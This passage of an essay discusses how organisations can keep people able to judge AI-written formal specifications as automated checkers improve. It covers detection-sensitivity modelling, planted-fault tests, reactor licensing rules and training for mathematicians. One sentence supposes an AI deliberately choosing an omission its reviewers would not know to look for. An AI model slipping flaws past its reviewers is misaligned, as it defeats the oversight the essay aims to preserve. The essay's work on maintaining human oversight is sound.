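| Ma and colleagues | Specified fixes to real software | Bug reports, known fixes and tests |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Specified contest problems | Official tests, and inputs that contestants wrote to break rival programs |
| Wang and colleagues | Specified programming puzzles | Puzzle descriptions, reference solutions and expert review |
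| Amster and colleagues | Judged whether a specification matched a request | Hand-written textbook programs and existing formal versions of competition problems |

Ma and colleagues say outright that no guarantee can connect a formal specification to an informal intention.

Researchers' need for an answer key doesn't show that machines need people to write specifications, because researchers would need a key to score even a perfect machine. The regress shows that human wishes have to come in at some point, but a person can have wishes without having any expertise.

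The main difficulty is that answer keys exist only for problems people have already dealt with. Somebody understood the Matplotlib bug well enough to fix it, and contestants had to understand how a rival's program worked to find an input that would break it. Nobody has an answer key for a new kind of power grid. We would have to trust a machine there because it did well on problems that have keys, which is roughly how we decide to trust human experts. But if people stop working through solutions, they will stop producing new answer keys, and it will be harder to tell when that trust is misplaced.

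### Comparing a restatement with what you want

One good reply to the regress, suggested by claimcheck, is that people may not need to write specifications or even read formal ones. A machine could write the specification, and another machine that hasn't seen the request could restate the specification in plain English. The person would only have to compare the restatement with what they wanted, which nobody else can do and which requires no knowledge of Lean.

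In Greenman's study, people made about half as many mistakes turning logic into English as turning English into logic. Machines also seem to do better in that direction, and Amster and colleagues note that researchers had seen this in Codex, an early OpenAI model. If machines do the translating, people only have to compare two pieces of English, which they have done all their lives.

The capture-the-flag experiment is less encouraging. Siu and colleagues gave participants some of the specifications as formulas, some as decision trees and some as indented English text. People preferred the English but weren't significantly more accurate with it. It was a symbol-by-symbol translation, so a more natural restatement might have worked better. But people could read that the blue agent had to be in a certain area by a certain step, and had trouble working out everything the constraints together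 still allowed, so the notation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

A restatement works best when it contradicts the request. Readers can easily see that removing the last element is different from removing the first. A missing clause is harder to notice because nothing in the restatement is wrong. "The output is in increasing order" omits the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input, but someone who compares it with a vague idea of sorting will probably approve it. The judge in claimcheck has an advantage because it can go through a written request line by line. A person who has written a request complete enough for this check has already done most of the specifying, in English. And in Shankar's study, people discovered some of their criteria only when they saw bad outputs.

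Machines could make the restatement more useful by adding consequences of the specification, such as "a program that always returns an empty list would pass". Recognising such a flaw is much easier than thinking of it, though how much easier depends on the subject. Almost anyone would object to a power grid specification that let hospitals be the last to get their electricity back. But only someone who knows how grids fail could say whether it matters that the voltage at one substation is allowed to sag for a fifth of a second. The person reading the restatement therefore needs to understand the grid, but doesn't need to know Lean or temporal logic.

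## How much expertise to keep, and how

An organisation that relies on people to spot bad specifications has to decide how good those people must be, then pay to keep them that good while machines do most of the work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how to put numbers on that decision. Gan and Gan imagine a team that reviews changes to an important piece of software, with an automated checker doing much of the detailed work until it stops. The team's *verification capacity* is its ability to detect a particular kind of error without that checker.

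### Measuring how well people detect errors

The team can measure its capacity by reviewing a mixture of faulty and sound changes. Its *hit rate* is the share of the faulty changes that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of the sound ones that it flags by mistake. The hit rate means little alone, because a reviewer who flags everything gets 100%. Gan and Gan combine the two rates in a standard measure, the *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

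d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. A team that flags half of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones has a d′ of 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. A team that guesses will flag both kinds equally often, so its d′ is 0.

To see what d′ measures, imagine that every change gives a reviewer some feeling of suspicion. Faulty changes feel more suspicious on average, but the feeling is noisy, so some sound changes feel worse than some faulty ones. The index is the distance between the two averages, in units of the noise. A second, independent source of evidence reduces the noise, but it doesn't double d′. Averaging two equally good sources multiplies d′ by the square root of 2, so it is d′² that doubles. Independent sources of evidence therefore add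 up in d′²:

d′² = baseline + skill + checker

The baseline is what people would notice without special training. Gan and Gan set its d′² at 0.25, enough to catch about 13% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Reviewers whose skill adds 2.46 have a total d′² of 2.71, which gives the 50% hit rate above. A checker that adds another 6.25 raises the total to 8.96 and the hit rate to 91.1%.

### Better checkers, weaker reviewers

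Reviewer skill worth 2.46 raises detection from 13% to 50% without a checker, from about 82% to 91% alongside the checker worth 6.25, and from 99.1% to 99.6% alongside an excellent checker worth 16. The reviewers are equally skilled in every case, but a manager who watches the error rate while the excellent checker is running will see almost no benefit from them.

Gan and Gan then calculate how much practice and training an organisation would pay for if it wanted to minimise its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. In their calculation, reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period, and the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time.

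| Checker | Skill the team keeps (in d′²) | Errors detected while the checker works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middling | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Excellent | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These are simulated figures. Gan and Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

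The organisation with the excellent checker has given up routine practice and pays for only a little training. It does this deliberately, knowing that skill fades, because it has decided that preventing the loss costs more than it is worth. Over a long run it misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker, but during breakdowns it misses 41.3%, against 23.0%. That may be a good trade-off for a website but a terrible one for a power grid.

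Management can instead set a minimum, such as being able to detect at least half of all errors at any moment. With the weak or middling checker, this rule adds no cost because the team already has enough skill to meet it. With the excellent checker, it raises total costs by about 15%, which seems small but depends on the invented inputs.

Gan and Gan prove, for a simplified version of the decision, that a better checker never leads the organisation to invest more in skill. The proof assumes that each extra bit of evidence is worth less than the last, which is true if the team accepts a false-alarm rate above about 2.3%, or if the checker catches at least half of the errors without skilled help. Better checking can make skill more valuable if the checker is weak and the limit on false alarms is very strict, or if the tool produces evidence that only an expert can interpret.

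### How much skill is enough

Suppose the team must detect 90% of errors while the checker is down, with 5% false alarms.

1. The team needs a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.926 (the last digit comes from the unrounded figures).
2. Squaring this gives 8.56.
3. The baseline supplies 0.25, so skill must supply the other 8.31.

This is about 3.4 times the skill that the organisation with the middling checker keeps, and 17 times what the one with the excellent checker keeps. The team can lower the requirement by accepting more false alarms. At a rate of 20%, it needs a skill of only 4.26. This is attractive for specifications because a false alarm usually means that somebody spends another day reading one that was fine.

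The team also needs enough skill to last until new training takes effect. Suppose it needs 1 unit of skill at each decision and loses 10% of its skill each period. New training takes effect four periods after the checker fails, so the existing skill has to cover four decisions. A team that starts with 1 unit has only 0.729 by the fourth decision, so it must start with 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.372 units.

To still detect 90% of errors at the fourth decision, a team needs a skill level of 8.31 × 1.372 = 11.4 at the start, which would let it detect about 96% on the day the checker failed.

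Four periods is optimistic for learning to vet a definition of the zeta function. If training takes ten years and people lose 10% of the skill each year, the organisation has to start with 1/0.9⁹, or about 2.6, times the expertise it requires. Trainees who are already partway through count towards this, so not all of it has to come from experienced staff. If many mathematicians stop taking graduate students, as Tsimerman has, fewer trained people will arrive in the 2030s, and nobody will be able to fix that quickly.

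### When the error is a wrong specification

Gan and Gan do not discuss wrong specifications, so applying their model to this problem goes beyond their paper, and parts of the model no longer fit.

In their scenario, everybody knows when the checker breaks and retraining starts at once, which is why the gap between the organisations nearly closes after ten periods. A wrong specification causes no such outage. The proof checker keeps working, but it doesn't help anyone notice a missing clause. For this kind of error, the team is always in the position of one whose checker has just failed, except that nothing prompts it to retrain.

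A better proof checker doesn't make people who can judge specifications less valuable, because the two catch different errors. If easier proofs lead the organisation to use ten times as many specifications, these people become more valuable. An organisation that counted all the harm from bad specifications would then spend more on people who can judge them.

Gan and Gan also simulate an organisation that bears 30% of the harm from its errors. With the middling checker, it keeps a skill level of 0.57, compared with 2.46 for an organisation that bears all the harm. At the start of a breakdown, it detects 23% of errors, compared with 50%. An organisation that never hears about most of its bad specifications would have much the same incentives, because it can only count the harm it knows about.

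The original warning applies directly to tools that check specifications, such as claimcheck. These tools catch the same errors as human reviewers, so the better they get, the less reason there is to pay for the reviewers. They can also get worse without an outage to alert anyone. For example, a tool that works well on textbook programs may miss many errors when the company moves on to port schedules.

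An organisation could measure all of this by planting faults. It would take specifications that experts have vetted, delete a clause from half of them, and give the whole set to reviewers who haven't seen them. If a reviewer flags 60% of the damaged ones and 10% of the sound ones, d′ is 0.253 + 1.282 = 1.535, and d′² is about 2.4. The organisation could then test the reviewers with the tool, and the tool alone, on comparable sets. If d′² is 2.4 for the reviewers and 6 for the tool, it should be about 8.4 for the two together. A combined d′² of 6.2 would mean either that the reviewers and the tool notice the same things or that the reviewers are deferring to the tool. Repeating the test on specifications from current work would show whether the tool still works well on them.

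The test has to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases measures d′² with a standard error of about 0.8, while the middling team's loss of skill in one period is only 0.37. Averaging over fifty reviewers would cut the error to about 0.11, just about enough to detect such a loss between two rounds, but would require ten thousand judgements per round. Reviewers can do this with specifications for sorting or booking rooms, but nobody will read two hundred specifications for power grids.

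Planted faults also test reviewers only on the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Experts can easily delete a clause they know belongs in a specification, but in a new field the dangerous omission may be one that nobody knows about. An AI that wanted to slip a flaw past its reviewers could also choose an omission of that kind, and Gan and Gan do not model an adversary that picks its errors.

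Reviewers who know they are being tested will look harder than usual. Slipping damaged specifications into their normal work without warning, and removing them before anyone uses them, would measure their usual vigilance. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That is a good reason not to tamper with a proof checker, but it is a weaker objection here, because the reviewers would come to distrust AI-drafted specifications, and people currently trust specifications too much.

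The model leaves out the skill of choosing problems. A hit rate can only be measured on cases where somebody knows the right answer, and no such cases exist for judging whether a company was right to spend the year on port schedules. An organisation could catch every planted fault and still have lost the ability to choose problems worth solving.

### Hands-on time and simulators

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. She recommended simulator practice where managers found this idea laughable. For someone who specifies port schedules, hands-on practice might mean spending an afternoon a month writing a scheduling program for a small harbour. The program will be worse than the AI's and will be thrown away, but writing it will teach the specifier about constraints that a training exercise might omit, such as tides and the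 crane crews' lunch breaks.

Simulators cost less because a crude one is often enough. Bainbridge says people can learn how a process basically behaves from a very primitive simulator, and can learn to detect some kinds of fault from simple pictures. But learning to recognise familiar faults doesn't prepare them for unfamiliar ones, and nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies. A set of planted specifications is a crude simulator in this sense, and people who practise on it probably learn more about looking for missing clauses than about harbours.

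Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that somebody must still check, for each task, whether exercises cover the range of cases that routine work used to supply. Nobody has done this for specification writers.

Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Gan and Gan's simulation suggests that this investment doesn't happen because the organisation with the best checker, which needs the most training to make up for what its people no longer do, has the least reason to pay for it.

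### Practice by law

Some regulators set the minimum amount of practice themselves. *Conditions of licenses*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires licensed operators of nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. During those shifts, they must hold a crew post that requires the licence and be responsible for its duties. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before going back to work.

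Operators also have to prove they can still do the job. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987) requires an operating test every year and a written examination as part of a training programme that starts again at least every two years. Each year operators must practise start-ups, shutdowns, losses of coolant, losses of electrical power and other listed events. They practise others, such as control rods that won't move, every two years. They can do much of this on a simulator if it closely resembles the plant.

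These rules may loosen. In September, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The final version is expected on 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

Airline pilots face a lighter requirement. Gan and Gan report that US pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. That may be too few to preserve much skill. In one of the German simulator studies, the long-haul captains had made about three times as many landings as the American rule requires, and several still flew outside the limits for their licence.

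In 2013 the American regulator also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because errors in manual handling were increasing. When the Department of Transportation's Inspector General audited the results in 2016, the regulator had not measured whether anything had changed. According to Gan and Gan, the auditors found that the regulator had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying, and that it was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand.

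The reactor rules avoid that problem by testing people every year. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations that rely on human checking borrow three things from these rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return to checking for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch. Counting hours is easier, but it would give full credit for time spent approving specifications without reading them.

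The European Union's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. But Gan and Gan point out that it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

A legal minimum like the one for reactor operators would take specification writers at least 56 hours a quarter. Reactor operators spend those hours running a plant that somebody has to run anyway. Reviewing specifications without machine help is also real work, so the rule would add only the extra time this takes compared with reviewing them with help. It is much harder to see who would enforce the rule, because anyone with a laptop can write a specification, whereas regulators know where the reactors are.

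### Training mathematicians

Practice rules are for people who have already learned the skill. The most detailed plans for teaching it come from mathematicians who worry about doctoral students, and universities could start using those plans next term.

Koberda would split a student's work into two modes. Students would work in *independent mode*, without AI, whenever the purpose is to develop or test an ability that the AI could otherwise supply. In *augmented mode*, they could use AI as aggressively as they like for their research. A thesis no longer shows much about its author's ability, so Koberda wants it to explain where the problem came from, which approaches failed, which tasks a machine did and how the student checked them. Examiners would spend much more of the defence changing a theorem's hypotheses and asking what goes wrong.

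In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) makes more specific proposals for examinations. Programmes would test *mathematical judgment*, which includes deciding whether a definition is too weak, too strong or circular. Perhaps 20 to 30% of a qualifying examination, which students must pass before starting research, would go to tasks such as finding a missing hypothesis, comparing two nearly identical definitions or diagnosing a flawed proof. In coursework, students would also turn an informal statement into a precise one. Specification writers need similar skills.

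One of Glickenstein's sample questions gives students the false claim that if a sequence of functions approaches a limit at every point, and the areas under their graphs approach the area under the limit, then the functions approach the limit at a uniform rate everywhere. Students must find a counterexample and state a similar theorem that is true. One counterexample is the powers x, x², x³ and so on, between 0 and 1. They shrink to 0 at every point below 1, and at 1 they stay at 1. The areas under them are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which shrink to 0, the area under the limit. But every power is above 1/2 at points close enough to 1, so the powers don't approach the limit at a uniform rate.

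A student could repair the claim by requiring that the functions be continuous on a closed interval, that their values at each point never increase from one function to the next, and that their limit be continuous. The powers of x satisfy every condition except the last, because their limit jumps from 0 to 1. Someone who has made fifty such repairs will be quicker to ask which assumptions a specification leaves unstated.

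For dissertations, Glickenstein would exclude any claim that the student cannot defend independently. This rule would drastically limit the use of opaque solutions. Students could still use a machine's proof to find out that something is true, but they couldn't build a thesis on it until they understood it.

These proposals require little work compared with a reactor operator's shifts. A department has to rewrite part of an examination and find the staff time for longer defences. The proposals also depend little on students' goodwill, which matters because Shen and Tamkin found that people who agree to work without AI often use it anyway. But oral examinations favour people who are confident, fluent and quick, as Koberda acknowledges, and nobody has tested whether any of these proposals produces better judgement. Glickenstein notes that there is little evidence even about which ordinary qualifying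 examinations work. The proposals also reach only future mathematicians, and most of the people who will specify port schedules never take a doctorate.

### Understanding some of the solutions

The most direct remedy is to require people to understand solutions before anyone uses them. Bainbridge similarly argued that if an operator in an industrial plant has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if better methods exist.

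If somebody had to explain every solution before it was used, the company would in effect be giving up check-based safety. Requiring this for a few solutions is more promising. A company could pick one solution in fifty at random and hold it back until somebody can explain it to a colleague. The choice has to be random because people would otherwise pick the short ones. The explanation also has to be compulsory, or people would probably ignore it, as the accountants did.

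The readers would be practising and also measuring how good the company's specifications are. Suppose one specification in twenty has a gap that anyone who studied the solution would notice. Then studying sixty solutions gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one such gap. If the readers find none, the company has some reason to worry less about its specifications.

Glickenstein's questions for oral examinations would serve as a standard for understanding. The reader should be able to say where the solution uses each assumption and what fails without it. If the reader can't find where an assumption matters, either the assumption isn't needed or the reader hasn't understood the solution.

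The burden of this rule depends on how readable solutions can be. The shortened Riemann proof shows that machines can simplify their own work a great deal, but even that version is far longer than anything a shipping company could have someone study. If no one can understand a sampled solution, the company must either use it anyway or ask for one that is easier to follow and perhaps less efficient. If it always used the original, the rule would soon have no effect. For a port, choosing the easier solution might add a few hours of ship waiting time a month, which seems worthwhile. But a hospital might reasonably refuse to use a worse treatment schedule for the sake of staff learning.

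### Following teams for years

All these remedies rest on evidence from other jobs or on no evidence. Gan and Gan propose a study that could show whether the skill declines and whether training prevents the decline. The study would use a *stepped-wedge* design, in which researchers introduce a checking tool in random order to teams that repeatedly do the same kind of task. Every team would eventually get the tool, so at any moment some would have had it for years and others for weeks. Organisations adopt tools gradually anyway, so randomising the order would take little extra effort.

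The researchers would test everyone before the tool arrived. They would then record how much people relied on it, what practice and training they got, and how well they did in regular tests without it. They would also randomly give some teams extra training, to see whether it makes up for lost practice. Unlike the Polish colonoscopy study, this design compares teams that have the tool with teams that don't over the same months.

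Repeated tests would also show how fast the skill fades, a rate needed to calculate the reserve. If a team's skill measures 4.0 one year and 3.4 the next, with hardly any practice in between, the team keeps about 85% of its skill a year.

To study specifications, the researchers would start with every team writing specifications, receiving machine-made solutions and studying them. Then, in random order, teams would stop seeing the solutions and get only the outputs and confirmation that the check had passed. Twice a year, everyone would look for planted faults, some of them outside their team's field. The study would take several years and need patient employers, and newcomers would have to be scored separately.

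If the teams that stopped reading solutions three years earlier catch as many missing clauses as those that stopped last month, experienced people can apparently keep the skill without understanding new solutions. If they catch fewer, and the extra training closes the gap, an organisation would know which training to buy and roughly what it costs. The worst result would be a decline that training doesn't reverse, because most companies would have stopped reading solutions by then.
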